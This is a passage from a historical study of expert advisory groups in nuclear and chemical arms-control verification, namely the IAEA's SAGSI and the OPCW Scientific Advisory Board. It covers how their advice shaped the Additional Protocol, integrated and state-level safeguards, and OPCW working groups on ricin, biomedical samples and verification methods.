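The legal basis for sampling under Part I was a clause in the model agreement that allows "other objective methods which have been demonstrated to be technically feasible". The field trials therefore helped to make the legal case for sampling as well as the technical one. In June 1995 the Board took note of Blix's plan to start on Part I, which no state had to ratify, and urged states to cooperate. According to the IAEA, most of the Part I measures were part of routine inspections by late 1999.

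Part II took longer. The staff considered interpreting the existing agreements more broadly, but each was a contract with a state, so the IAEA could not interpret it alone. Rockwood recalls that they also decided against amending the 1972 model, because governments might use the opportunity to weaken it. The remaining option was to add a protocol to existing agreements. The staff wrote the first draft in the second half of 1995, after consulting governments informally and taking further advice from SAGSI. Rosenthal and colleagues mention this advice but do not attribute any provision to it.

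In June 1996 the Board set up Committee 24, open to all member states, to negotiate the text. The committee finished in April 1997, and the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol on 15 May. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* attributes this speed to the fairly complete draft the Secretariat had supplied. Rockwood says the result looked "remarkably like" the version she and Hooper had first written. Norman Wulf, the American negotiator, agreed on the 2005 panel that the expanded declaration and the new right of access had been in the draft from the start, but said that most of the other articles came out of bargaining between states. The United States wanted strong inspection rights, while Germany, Spain, Italy, Japan and Belgium wanted more protection for states.

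The protocol included some compromises. The staff wanted reports on trade in "dual-use" equipment, which has both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, but governments would not agree. The protocol requires reports only on exports of equipment made specially for nuclear use, based on a list from a voluntary scheme that the Board had approved in 1993. Rockwood doubts that states would have accepted any protocol without strict rules on confidentiality. States also refused to approve it until the five nuclear-weapon states promised to conclude protocols of their own.

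The protocol includes three ideas from the chemical treaty, despite the cool reception in 1993. Staff had listed multiple-entry visas and simpler approval of inspectors among the treaty's lessons, and SAGSI had recommended managed access.

The protocol dealt better with sites like Tuwaitha than with secret sites elsewhere. Jill Cooley, a senior IAEA official, told the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory panel that inspectors had used the new right of access close to 200 times in the latest reporting year, in 30 countries, but had made fewer than a handful of visits to places that states had not listed. Myron Kratzer, who had negotiated the 1972 model for the United States, pointed out that a state with a secret plant would hardly list it. The IAEA still needed information from other sources to find such a plant.

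### Integrated safeguards

States with protocols faced the new measures on top of the old ones, and those with large nuclear industries already felt over-inspected. When the Board approved the protocol, several governors asked for the two sets of measures to be combined. In November 1997 SAGSI advised the IAEA to define possible combined systems "without delay" and to consider far-reaching changes.

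The result was "integrated safeguards", a concept that Carlson says originated with SAGSI. But Bytchkov and Carlson later traced the idea to the IAEA's experience in Iraq, where routine inspections resumed only after the agency had concluded that nothing undeclared remained. Mayhew thinks the Secretariat and the member states each had their own reasons to pursue it. The best support for Carlson's claim is that in 1993, four years before the protocol, SAGSI proposed trading routine inspections for a better chance of detecting secret plants.

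Spent fuel is an example of this trade. A state must reprocess it before using the plutonium in a bomb. Under the old rules, inspectors checked the fuel every three months because they had to assume that a secret reprocessing plant might already exist, in Hooper's phrase, "on the other side of the hill". If the IAEA has good grounds to believe that there is no such plant, it can assume that a state that diverted fuel would first have to build one. Inspectors would then have more time to detect the diversion and could visit less often.

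A state must first have a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol. The IAEA must then conclude that the state has diverted no declared material and that there is no sign of undeclared material or activities. After reaching this "broader conclusion", the agency designs a plan for the state as a whole, usually with fewer routine inspections. It first reached the conclusion for two states in its report for 1999, and for seven in the next year's report. Reaching it for Japan took years of work.

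The Secretariat developed the framework with SAGSI and other outside experts, and the Board took note of it in 2002 after little discussion. No state had to accept obligations beyond those in its agreement and protocol.

The danger is that a state could deceive the IAEA in the first stage and then face fewer inspections in the second. Bytchkov and Carlson concede that the methods for concluding that a state had hidden nothing were not developed enough, and that the process was not transparent enough.

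### The review of the Safeguards Criteria

In 2003 and 2004 SAGSI reviewed the Safeguards Criteria. Carlson, then its chair, reports that the group favoured random and short-notice inspections, more remote monitoring and closer cooperation with national accounting systems.

Random inspections can catch activity that a state could hide between scheduled visits. Suppose a state needs two months to irradiate undeclared uranium in a reactor and remove it. If inspectors always come in March, June, September and December, the state can do the work between visits. If they choose four months at random and give no warning, the chance that they miss both months of the work is 8/12 × 7/11, or 42 percent. The same number of visits therefore gives them a 58 percent chance of coming during the work. However, all four visits might fall between January and April, leaving eight months without a check. For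 material that a state could turn into bomb components within weeks, inspectors would need to come much more often or have some other way of watching it.

The IAEA already had the right to make some unannounced inspections under the 1972 model. But as Rockwood points out, inspectors could hardly surprise a government if they first had to apply to its embassy for a visa. Even a method the IAEA already had authority to use could therefore depend in practice on a concession in the protocol, in this case on visas.

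Remote monitoring uses cameras and other instruments that work unattended and transmit their data, so inspectors need to travel less. The IAEA was already expanding its use before SAGSI's review, from 14 systems in 2000 to 86 in 2004.

In this review and its other work, SAGSI also pressed for "differentiation", which means adjusting inspections to the state as well as the type of plant. The IAEA would concentrate on the routes by which a particular state could obtain weapons material. The Criteria required much the same checks at similar plants everywhere. As a result, Carlson argues, inspectors spent most of their effort in the countries with the largest nuclear industries and too little where the risk of weapons development was high. The 1972 model had always allowed the IAEA to take a state's circumstances into account, but the agency had made little use of this. States were bound to ask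 whether differentiation was fair. Larrimore, by then a consultant to the IAEA's planning division, recalls the introduction of "differentiation without discrimination" as a guiding principle, though the principle did not specify which differences should count.

The review is weaker evidence of influence than the advice of 1993. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* quotes the IAEA's statement on safeguards for 2004, according to which SAGSI found the Criteria "basically sound" and made wider use of integrated safeguards a key priority. The essay takes this as a sign that the IAEA was weakening its accounting of nuclear material when it should have been strengthening it. Carlson lists the methods SAGSI favoured but does not identify a rule that changed because of the review. SAGSI probably sped up changes that were already under way.

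In June 2005 the Board set up a committee of states, Committee 25, to recommend further ways of strengthening safeguards. Several governments insisted that it must not duplicate SAGSI's work. The Secretariat gave it proposals on laboratories, satellite images and trade information, some of which required only voluntary help. Mayhew describes how delegations opened meetings with prepared political statements, argued about costs and blocked the creation of technical working groups. By February 2007 the delegations had not agreed on a single recommendation. SAGSI and the staff could still improve how inspectors used their existing access, but only governments could extend it, and they were no longer united by the shock of Iraq.

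## 1993 to 2011: the chemical weapons treaty requires a scientific advisory board

Unlike SAGSI, the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board is required by a treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997.

### What the negotiators agreed and what they left open

France proposed a scientific advisory council in 1987, during the negotiations in Geneva. According to Lawand's *Scientific Advisory Board of the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, France reasoned that scientific advances could undermine the treaty, above all its inspections, unless the future organisation kept up with them. France later added that scientists could rise above differences between states and assess developments objectively. Lawand, a legal officer at the OPCW in its first year, doubted that science was ever that neutral, but thought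 this made an independent board all the more necessary.

The proposal met little resistance at first because it was vague. According to The Trench's *Constructive ambiguity, or the insertion of science review in the CWC*, every negotiating country came to accept that the organisation would need scientific advice. The countries disagreed about how to divide responsibility between the Director-General and the member states, and settled on wording that each delegation could interpret in its own way.

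Two paragraphs of Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention provide for the board. Paragraph 21(h) requires the Conference of the States Parties to review scientific and technological developments that could affect the Convention, and to direct the Director-General to set up a board of independent experts. The board is meant to enable the Director-General to give specialised advice to the Conference, the Executive Council or individual states. Paragraph 45 makes the Director-General responsible for the board's organisation and functioning. The Director-General appoints its members in consultation with states and, after consulting the board, may set up temporary working groups of experts on specific issues.

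Formally, the Board advises the Director-General, who advises governments. The two paragraphs do not specify how many members the Board has, how much control governments have over appointments, who may see the reports, or whether the Director-General must respond to them.

*The Role of the Scientific Community Within the Context of the Convention*, a draft article from about 1994 by the Preparatory Commission for the OPCW, traces the "convoluted provision" in paragraph 45 to disagreements among the negotiators. The draft envisaged a stronger board than the one states later accepted, one that could take questions from any state, identify new chemicals for the Schedules, and report to the Executive Council every year. The Preparatory Commission, which was preparing for the OPCW's launch, failed to agree on the board's terms of reference in four years of work. After the treaty entered into force,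 states had a deadline and a Director-General to deal with, and the Conference adopted the terms on 5 December 1997.

### Choosing the members

Membership was the last point to be resolved. Developing countries argued that a preference for people with access to the newest science would favour rich countries, and they wanted seats shared equitably among the five regional groups. Developed countries objected that this would politicise the Board. Under the compromise Lawand describes, the Director-General selects the members but must achieve "a fair distribution of appointments from the regions". In the terms of reference, states also limited the choice to people they had nominated, although the Convention requires the Director-General only to consult them.

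This caused trouble immediately. By mid-April 1998 states had put forward 87 names, and the Director-General had to ask for more, complaining that too few were eminent. The final field was 108 nominees from 44 states, according to *The First Year of the OPCW Scientific Advisory Board* by Carpenter, a former vice-president of the chemical company Monsanto and the Board's first vice-chairman. Of the original 20 members, eight came from the Western group, four each from Asia and Eastern Europe, and two each from Africa and Latin America. The Conference raised the number to 25 in December 2004. At the next session, nine of the 24 members present were from the Western group and three from Africa, so the balance had shifted only slightly.

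Members may serve up to two consecutive three-year terms. Lawand warned that if everyone's term ended at the same time, nobody would be left to pass on experience. This nearly happened in 2004, when the founding members reached the six-year limit. At the March 2005 session, the Director-General welcomed 17 new members, at most five of whom filled the additional seats.

### Seven functions

The OPCW's *Terms of Reference of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011) contains both the terms, as amended in 2004, and the rules of procedure. The Board's functions are to:

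- assess scientific and technological developments relevant to the Convention and report on them to the Director-General;
- advise, as necessary, on changes to the Annex on Chemicals that states have proposed;
- coordinate the temporary working groups;
- advise the Secretariat on request, including on technical cooperation and assistance;
- assess the scientific merit of a present or proposed verification method, if the Director-General requests it;
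- advise the Conference's periodic reviews of the Convention, when the Conference so directs;
- assess emerging technologies and new equipment that could be of use in verification.

The Board can assess verification methods, the function closest to the inspectors' daily work, only at the Director-General's request. A Director-General who does not want a method examined can therefore choose not to ask. In practice the restriction was looser, because the Board can report on new equipment and new science without a request, and these subjects quickly lead to questions of method. The Board could also answer more broadly than it was asked. When the Director-General asked for comments on the results of one round of laboratory tests, the Board replied in the OPCW's *Report of the Third Session of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2000) that the whole approach to testing might be counterproductive.

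The limit on the Schedules was firmer. Only states can propose changes to them, so the Board may comment on a proposal but may not make one. When it discussed new poisons in March 2005, it acknowledged that some governments had reasons for not wanting to add any to the Schedules. It suggested instead that states give the OPCW information about such chemicals, in confidence if necessary, and that the inspectors' reference database include them.

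The Board's chair drafts the agenda in consultation with the Director-General, who can add any item within the terms of reference. The Board then adopts the agenda. The Council and the Conference can ask the Director-General to call extra meetings.

### Rules of procedure

The Director-General presented the rules to the Executive Council in October 1998. The Board elects its chair every year and adopts its reports by consensus. If members cannot agree on a conclusion, the report has to reflect the minority view "as appropriate". The Board did this at its second session, in April 1999. Most members thought the Convention should treat the salts of certain listed chemicals like the chemicals themselves, since it is easy to turn one into the other. The report also recorded a dissenting view that this conclusion might need more data.

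The Board's sessions are closed, and observers need the Director-General's written permission. Every member signs a secrecy agreement. Members must disclose any activity that could affect their impartiality, or appear to, and must report such activities by colleagues. The Director-General can then ask the member to give up either the activity or the Board's work. Formal communication with states must go through the Secretariat. This makes it harder for governments to lobby members, but it also leaves the Board dependent on the staff to convey its views. But by February 2004 members were meeting delegations and regional groups, and the Board asked for this to become a regular part of its work.

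Neither document requires the OPCW to publish the Board's reports. Lawand pointed out the omission in 1998 and argued for some form of public access. The OPCW has published them, though, and the list on its web page *Scientific Advisory Board* goes back to the first session.

Lawand also compared the design with three other advisory bodies. The IAEA had a general Scientific Advisory Committee from 1958, which was separate from SAGSI. The Board of Governors appointed the committee's members. Political disputes within the agency spread to the committee, and the Board suspended it in 1988. The scientific body under the climate convention consisted of government representatives, and by 1998 it had failed to set up expert panels because states could not agree on their members. The technology panel under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, had done much better, and governments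 had cut permitted production on the basis of its reports.

Lawand concluded that advisers should serve as individuals and that the structure should shield them from the organisation's political organs. The examples support only the first point. Members of the successful ozone panel served as individuals, but governments appointed them and received their reports directly. Passing advice through a director general may still be useful for other reasons.

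### A working group from start to finish

A board of 25 cannot cover every field the Convention involves, so temporary working groups, such as the one on biomedical samples, do much of the detailed work.

Investigators who arrive weeks after a suspected chemical attack may find nothing conclusive in the soil, but the victims' blood and urine may still contain biomarkers, which are traces of a poison such as its breakdown products or the compounds it forms with proteins. The Convention provides for taking blood and urine samples in investigations of alleged use, but the OPCW had no means of analysing them.

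The Director-General had raised the subject with the Board by early 2000, but without specific questions. The Board replied that it would set up a group when he had some. Nearly four years later the Secretariat presented the results of a survey, which appear in the OPCW's *Report of the Sixth Session of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2004). Twelve member states had answered. Six reported relevant capabilities, and none had a laboratory accredited for this kind of analysis. The Board called for a working group, and the Director-General established one.

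Under the rules, the Director-General gives each group's chair a mandate that states the issue and the time limit. The biomedical group had to identify the best biomarkers and methods, find the gaps, and suggest how to build a network of laboratories. The Board's chair appoints a group's chair, who must be a Board member, with the Director-General's approval. The other experts may come from states' lists or from suggestions by Board members, so the Director-General has a wider choice than for the Board itself. The list for the biomedical group had 23 people, including specialists from Britain's Porton Down laboratory, the Dutch research institute TNO and the US Army.

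Seventeen of them met in The Hague for three days in November 2004. In their report, printed in full in the OPCW's *Report of the Seventh Session of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2005), they rejected copying the system used for soil and other environmental samples. Under that system the OPCW sends out test samples containing chemicals that a laboratory must identify, and it designates laboratories partly on the results. These "proficiency tests" were designed for fairly high concentrations, whereas a blood sample might contain only a trace. Few laboratories could do such work, and the reference compounds they needed were scarce and expensive. Some results would also be ambiguous, since cyanide in the blood, for instance, may come from smoking. The working group thus reversed the advice of an earlier group of experts, which had recommended a system like the environmental one in 1999.

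A working group sends its report to the Board's chair, with a copy to the Director-General. The Board reviews the report and forwards any comments. It can disagree publicly with the specialists, but it must attach their report to its own annual report "without modification". The Board agreed with the specialists on biomedical samples, and added that the OPCW should start with the methods available instead of waiting for standard ones. Publication can also come before the Board's review. According to the OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2014), the Board's chairman and the Director-General agreed to send a later group's report to states two months before the Board was due to discuss it.

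The last step is the Director-General's response. The terms and rules do not require one, but it became customary for the Director-General to send the Executive Council a note with comments and recommendations. For example, the note on the Board's session that ended on 10 February 2006 is dated 8 March. In September 2021 the Director-General fully supported the Board's recommendations, according to the OPCW (2022), but a favourable reply does not provide a budget.

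The biomedical group's second report led to a long discussion of costs in February 2006, recorded in the OPCW's *Report of the Eighth Session of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2006). The Board decided that the project was affordable because most of the expense would fall on states whose laboratories wanted to take part. A year later the new head of the OPCW Laboratory told the group that proposals for extra staff and equipment had not been approved. TNO had offered to prepare samples for a first exercise and was asking the Dutch foreign ministry for the money.

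In its final report, attached to the OPCW's *Report of the Ninth Session of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2007), the group considered its mandate complete and handed the work over to the OPCW Laboratory and experts from member states. The Board accepted a four-stage plan, which it expected to progress slowly: sharing knowledge, practice exercises, proficiency tests and the designation of laboratories. The OPCW now has designated laboratories for biomedical as well as environmental samples, according to the *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a student guide from the World Federation of United Nations Associations.

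The eventual outcome closely matches the Board's plan, so this is probably the most important change in laboratory practice to come out of the early groups. It might have happened in some form without them, because the Convention already provided for the analysis and the Board itself noted that many states were developing the capability anyway out of fear of terrorism.

### Advice that led to changes, and advice that did not

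The OPCW has sometimes overlooked the Board's earliest temporary working groups. *Temporary working groups of the OPCW Scientific Advisory Board*, a poster by two OPCW staff, Hotchkiss and Clapham, describes the group on the convergence of chemistry and biology, which started in 2011, as the "first". By then the Board had already used at least six, on ricin, adamsite, analytical procedures, equipment, the destruction of chemical weapons, and biomedical samples.

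The ricin group's advice is the easiest to trace to a decision. Ricin, a poison found in castor beans, is on Schedule 1, which has the strictest rules. In December 1997 the Conference asked for the Board's advice on when producers have to declare it. The group concluded that castor-oil factories should not have to report under Schedule 1, because they destroy the ricin and never isolate it. The Director-General accepted this in 1999 and recommended that the Conference endorse it. The Conference asked for further study first, but in May 2000 it decided that the factories were exempt.

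Advice from a single member could take effect faster. In March 2005 the diplomat who led the Council's consultations on the chemical industry asked about "captive use", in which a plant makes a listed chemical and consumes it in the same process. Herbert de Bisschop of Belgium coordinated a study. The Secretariat published the findings on 1 November, and nine days later the Conference took a decision that, according to the Board's next report, was based on them. Both cases meet the test of influence, but they changed the rules on declarations, so any effect on inspections was indirect.

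The Board's influence on inspection practice is harder to trace. The Board had argued that the Director-General must be free to have the Secretariat buy the equipment it needs. In 2002 and 2003 the Conference adopted procedures for adding items to the list of approved equipment and for revising their specifications. In February 2004 the Board found that the Secretariat had not yet used either procedure and urged it to do so. A year later the Secretariat was using both. The timing suggests that the Board's pressure helped, but the reports do not include the Secretariat's reasons.

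In 2004 the Board said that inspectors could rely much more on cameras at plants that destroy chemical weapons, and in 2005 the Secretariat reported that it had cut staff partly by doing so. But the idea was probably the Secretariat's own, because in 1998 it had written a paper on replacing inspectors with equipment.

The Board had to repeat its advice on laboratory testing. In 2000 it complained that the OPCW gave too much attention to scoring the tests and too little to what laboratories could learn from them. In 2004 it added that the tests were too easy to show whether a laboratory could find traces in difficult samples. In 2007 members agreed to adopt a new test format, although some wanted another trial first. The Board had also recommended in 2000 that the reference database include riot control agents and certain breakdown products that are not on the Schedules, and stressed that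 this would not alter the Schedules. The database still contained no unscheduled chemicals in 2004, and in 2007 a working group recommended that the OPCW consider adding some.

Scientific advice made the least progress where it reopened a political bargain. The Director-General accepted the majority view on salts in 1999, but the Conference again asked for more study. In 2006 a Board member, Bob Mathews, showed from the negotiating record that negotiators had deliberately left certain salts out of the Schedules. The chairman of the talks had dropped the issue in the final stage because it remained controversial. The Board's chemistry was sound, but negotiators had already settled the question on other grounds.

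The Board's advice on the phrase "production by synthesis" had a similar outcome. In 1999 the Board concluded that chemical and biological production could no longer be clearly distinguished on scientific grounds, and that the rules should be based on the product instead of the process. The topic was still on the OPCW agenda for the Board's session of November 2011.

The Board avoided such a conflict over adamsite, an arsenic compound that armies once produced for warfare and police forces used for riot control. States had been declaring their stocks in different ways. The Board found that safety and environmental concerns meant adamsite was no longer acceptable for riot control, and left the legal implications to others.

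### Money and attention

When the Conference approved the terms of reference in 1997, it also decided that the OPCW would pay only for the Board's annual meeting. Extra sessions and all working groups had to take place at no cost to the organisation, so members needed their governments, employers or other sponsors to pay for their travel. An expert whose government pays for travel has at least one tie to it, although a former member wrote in a blog post published by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (2022), that serving as individuals "separates the science from the politics". A country that cannot pay may also not be able to send anyone.

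Lawand suggested that members disclose their funding every year, as ozone panel members did. The rules of October 1998 require this, which can reveal conflicts of interest but does not remove them. In 2006 an Italian member proposed holding a second meeting that year in Bologna, with support from the Italian authorities, the university and the Italian chemical industry, whose plants the OPCW inspects. The OPCW set up a trust fund for the Board in April 2006, but the fund relied on voluntary contributions, and the Secretariat was still appealing for them in January 2022.

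The Board also had difficulty getting attention. In 2004 it had to ask the Secretariat to give clear presentations and to send agendas and background papers at least three weeks before a meeting. The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2003) was the Board's first major survey of science for governments. It went to states under a note dated 23 April 2003, five days before the review conference the Board had written it for. Government experts met to discuss its findings, and the report on their meeting is dated February 2004.

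Smallwood's 2010 doctoral thesis, *Truth, science and chemical weapons*, draws on interviews and a long placement inside the OPCW. Smallwood found that the experts' effectiveness depended partly on institutional support, and that governments used science to speed up, slow down or divert policy. The Board's early record fits these findings. Its legal position was secure from the start, but it had little money and needed others to put its advice on the agenda.

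### SAGSI and the SAB compared

The two groups differ most in what outsiders can see.

| | SAGSI | SAB |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Decision of the IAEA Director General, 1975 | Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, with terms of reference adopted by the Conference |
| Appointment | Director General chooses from states' nominees; three-year terms, no fixed limit on renewal | Director-General chooses from states' nominees after consultation; three-year terms, at most two in a row |
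| Agenda | Director General approves it; much of it comes from the Secretariat, but members can raise subjects | Chair drafts it with the Director-General, and the Board adopts it; formal reviews of verification methods only at the Director-General's request |
| Publication | Reports go only to the Director General and the Secretariat | No written requirement, but the OPCW has published session reports since 1998 |
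| Duty to respond | No publicly known duty | No written duty; by custom the Director-General sends comments to the Executive Council |
| Working groups | A smaller group meets between plenaries | Temporary groups with a mandate, a deadline and outside experts; the Board must attach their reports unchanged |

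## 2012 to 2015: private advice at the IAEA, published advice at the OPCW

In June 2012 several governments attacked a way of planning inspections that the IAEA had been developing for more than a decade. Six months later the OPCW's Director-General commissioned a study of how his organisation carried out verification. Both organisations were considering whether to judge a country as a whole, using information from many sources, instead of judging one plant at a time. SAGSI had advised the IAEA on this in private, while the OPCW published its experts' advice along with the Director-General's reply.

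### From the plant to the state

The state-level concept starts from the country, not from the type of plant as the Safeguards Criteria do. IAEA staff work out how that country could obtain material for a bomb. The IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) calls this "acquisition path analysis". Staff list every technically plausible path and break it into steps. They then decide what inspectors would need to detect at each step, which steps matter most, and which measures to use.

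The IAEA gives the example of a state whose only nuclear facility is a reactor. Such a state could remove spent fuel and extract the plutonium at a secret plant, so staff would look for signs of reprocessing, for instance by taking environmental samples at research institutes and studying what is known about the country's research.

In *IAEA Safeguards System*, a paper from a Russian-American dialogue of experts, Bytchkov and Cooley explain that a path counts as plausible if the state could acquire one significant quantity within five years. Suppose two countries have identical reactors. Staff estimate that the first, which has experienced chemists and suitable laboratories, could secretly extract 8 kilograms of plutonium in two years, while the second would need six. The path counts only for the first country, although inspectors would still check the declared fuel in both. If staff cut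 their estimate for the second country to four and a half years, the path would count there too. This approach can save the IAEA a great deal of work, but much depends on staff estimates of what a country could do.

Six "state-specific factors" also affect the plan:

- the type of safeguards agreement, and the conclusion the IAEA has reached about the state;
- the state's nuclear industry and technical capabilities;
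- the capabilities of its national accounting system;
- whether the IAEA can use certain measures there, such as unannounced inspections;
- how well the state cooperates;
- the IAEA's past experience in the state.

According to the IAEA, staff assess these factors objectively, leave out political considerations and do not use the factors to grade states. The path analysis does not involve judging a state's intentions.

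SAGSI had a part in the concept from early on. According to Mayhew's *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today*, SAGSI already called for "State-as-a-whole" approaches in its 1997 advice on integrated safeguards. Mayhew could quote this advice because the IAEA's online library has a copy of SAGSI's report, so not all of the group's advice has stayed confidential. The IAEA began applying a state-level approach in Australia in 2001. According to Carlson, SAGSI worked closely with the Secretariat on the approach, which put into practice the group's call to differentiate between states. This is good evidence that SAGSI promoted the general idea, but it does not show that any of the six factors came from SAGSI. Mayhew traces path analysis to tools that the IAEA developed during and just after Programme 93+2.

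SAGSI also chose the term "information-driven" to describe the new system. Carlson told Mayhew that the group had considered "risk-informed", a familiar term in nuclear safety, but feared that governments would take it to mean subjective judgements. "Information-driven" was meant to be neutral, but some governments took it to mean driven by intelligence agencies, and the IAEA stopped using the term after 2011.

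### What the objectors feared

In 2010 the IAEA's head of safeguards, Herman Nackaerts, called in a speech for a less prescriptive approach that made better use of all available information. In the foreword to the IAEA's *Development and Implementation Support Programme for Nuclear Verification 2012–2013*, the safeguards department more bluntly promised safeguards "more focused on areas of concern". Mayhew thinks Nackaerts wanted to explain an existing practice but gave diplomats the impression that it was new. The annual safeguards report to the Board in June 2012 described state-specific factors and evaluation groups in more detail than before. At the Board's meeting that month, governments asked how the concept differed from integrated safeguards and where the IAEA was already using it.

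Russia objected most strongly. In a General Conference committee that year, its delegation accused the Secretariat of applying the Conference's resolutions selectively and making decisions "behind closed doors". Hibbs (2012), in *Russia's Safeguards Problem*, reported that many people in Vienna still did not understand the objections in detail five months after the June meeting, and that the Russian government had declined to discuss them with him. Most of the people he asked thought the real problem was Russia's relations with the West. They may be right, but the objections also raised substantive questions about safeguards.

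One concern was the IAEA's discretion. The Criteria were rigid, but they applied the same rules to every state. Russia asked for a list of the state-specific factors, and it and a few other states worried that using them would give subjective results. Some states thought that considering the quality of a state's national accounting system would work against developing countries. Others asked how the IAEA could measure cooperation. The Secretariat answered that it would look at whether a state sent its reports on time, let inspectors in, replied to questions and issued visas. Mayhew considers this quantifiable, and it largely is, but the number of late reports does not determine how many extra inspections a state should get. Bytchkov and Cooley wrote in 2020 that it was still unclear how the IAEA assessed the factors and applied them to a particular state.

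Russia also complained of double standards. South Korea had enriched uranium with a laser without reporting it, and in 2005 the IAEA dropped the matter without finding South Korea non-compliant, while it pursued Iran for failing to report its activities. In the Carnegie Endowment's *The Politics of Safeguards* (2015), the transcript of a panel discussion, the Russian analyst Anton Khlopkov asked whether the new system would treat South Korea as a normal state or hold this episode against it. Hibbs found some Western experts who shared the objection in principle. Many people answered that Iran's deception had been far more systematic, and Hibbs noted that the South Korean case had nothing to do with the state-level concept as such. But it did show why a state might not trust the IAEA to weigh past conduct evenly.

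The sharpest dispute was over intelligence. Grigory Berdennikov, Russia's governor on the IAEA Board, argued in October 2014 that the IAEA expected governments to "simply trust the Secretariat's choice of information". He feared the Secretariat might become a "supranational structure tasked to collect and analyse intelligence information". Mayhew calls such fears unfounded, noting that the IAEA had quickly exposed American evidence about Iraq as "not authentic" and that it checks allegations before acting on them.

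This addresses concerns about false intelligence better than concerns about selective intelligence. Khlopkov, giving a personal view, said he knew of two countries that had supplied information for the IAEA's 2011 report on Iran while holding other information back. If a government passes on accurate information only about its rivals, careful checking will confirm it, and the rivals will still get more attention than equally suspect allies. The IAEA maintains that most of its information comes from the inspected states and its own inspections, which limits the problem but does not remove it.

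Finally, Russia wanted the Board to approve the concept. The Secretariat replied that it was only using its existing authority, and that the Board had taken note of integrated safeguards in 2002. Some states suspected that the IAEA would use the concept to apply measures from the Additional Protocol in countries that had never accepted one.

### Two reports to the Board

In September 2012 the General Conference asked the Director General, Yukiya Amano, to report on the state-level concept. His August 2013 report explained path analysis, listed the six factors and set out principles, including that safeguards must be non-discriminatory and technically based. Mayhew describes the reaction as "vitriolic". Some delegates were unfamiliar with terms that the staff had used for years. Senior officials added to the confusion by contradicting each other about whether integrated safeguards and the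 state-level concept were the same thing.

In November 2013 the Secretariat changed its method and invited every member state to submit written comments and questions. Between January and July 2014 it held six technical meetings on the issues they had raised, and it put its presentations on a website for governments. The result was the IAEA's much longer *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). It stated that the IAEA would use the protocol's measures only in countries with a protocol in force, and that inspectors' checks on nuclear material would remain at the core of safeguards. It also repeated that the concept created no new rights or obligations. The General Conference included this last assurance in its resolution that year.

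According to Mayhew, the document was well received, even by some of the more vocal critics. Berdennikov gave his speech two months later, so the document did not satisfy everyone. The PIR Center (2022), a Russian think tank, later published a study of the risk that safeguards would become politicised, with the state-level concept as a central subject.

The IAEA went ahead with individual approaches for states. It had written them for 53 states by 2014 and updated them all by 2016. By the end of 2019 it had approaches for 131 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, which held 97 percent of the safeguarded material in all states with such agreements. According to Bytchkov and Carlson, these approaches replaced the Safeguards Criteria. The IAEA had therefore changed its central inspection method without amending a treaty, but only after two years of argument with governments whose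 approval it believed it did not need.

### Would publishing SAGSI's advice have helped?

Some years before the dispute, Carlson suspected that a politicised Board was a good reason to keep SAGSI's reports private. The meetings of 2012 and 2013 support this view, because a delegation that had a SAGSI paper favouring different treatment for different states could have quoted it as proof of discrimination.

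But when Russia complained about secrecy, the Secretariat could hardly reassure it by pointing to SAGSI, which also met in private. Some governments believed that the IAEA had consulted only certain states about the concept, and SAGSI could easily add to that impression because only a minority of member states had a national in the group. Laura Rockwood, the lawyer who had drafted the Additional Protocol, told the Carnegie panel that the Secretariat had learned the importance of explaining itself to governments more clearly and more often, though she also thought that some of the challenges were not made in good faith. Bytchkov and Cooley recommend that the Secretariat report on its methods while it is still developing them, rather than present them as a "fait accompli".

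The dispute over the phrase "information-driven" can be used to argue for either private or published advice. SAGSI chose the phrase carefully but still misjudged how diplomats would interpret it, which suggests that publishing the group's advice could have started the dispute sooner. But the dispute would probably have been easier to settle in 2002, when the IAEA had only begun to use state-level approaches, than in 2012.

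Publication alone would probably have changed little, because governments already had plenty to read about the concept. It had appeared in annual safeguards reports, reports to the General Conference and the IAEA's published strategy. The 2010 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had welcomed an "information-driven system of verification". Mayhew notes that the annual safeguards report is very large, that one diplomat in a small mission may cover many subjects, and that diplomats change posts every few years. A technical paper from SAGSI might also have gone unread. The meetings of 2014 worked better, probably because they began with the governments' own questions.

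The public record does not show whether SAGSI foresaw the dispute. The group served as a check on what states would accept, so it should have caught this kind of problem. It may have missed the danger, warned the Secretariat and been ignored, or never been asked. Russia's position may also have depended so much on Syria, Iran and relations with Washington that no expert advice would have made a difference.

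The group's later role is just as unclear. In 2020 Bytchkov and Cooley wrote that nobody had independently assessed the state-level approaches, and that experts outside the Secretariat could not see them. Even the state concerned does not see its own. Taken literally, this means SAGSI had not reviewed them either, although its terms of reference cover the effectiveness of inspections. If SAGSI did review them in confidence, that did not reassure governments that didn't know about the review.

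### The OPCW asks for a review

On 20 December 2012 the OPCW's Director-General formally asked the Scientific Advisory Board to examine inspection methods, by approving the terms of reference for a temporary working group on verification. The group was to answer six questions:

- Which methods used under other treaties could help the OPCW?
- How could states make sure that they identified every plant they had to declare?
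- How should they declare complex mixtures of organic chemicals?
- How could inspectors make the best use of sampling and analysis?
- Which new technologies would be useful?
- How could the Secretariat keep up with science?

The OPCW's *Verification* (2015), the group's final report, lists 19 members, led by the Spanish chemist Roberto Martínez-Álvarez. Eight belonged to the Scientific Advisory Board. The others included a staff member from the IAEA, another from the organisation preparing to verify the nuclear test ban, two former OPCW employees, and representatives of the American Chemistry Council and an Indian chemical company. The group met six times between March 2013 and May 2015. It interviewed OPCW staff about gaps in their work and heard from specialists at the IAEA, the World Health Organization and Europol.

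Governments could follow the work as it progressed. The OPCW sent them its *Report of the First Meeting* (2013) with a note dated one week after the meeting. The note on its *Summary of the Fourth Meeting* (2014) is dated the last day of that meeting.

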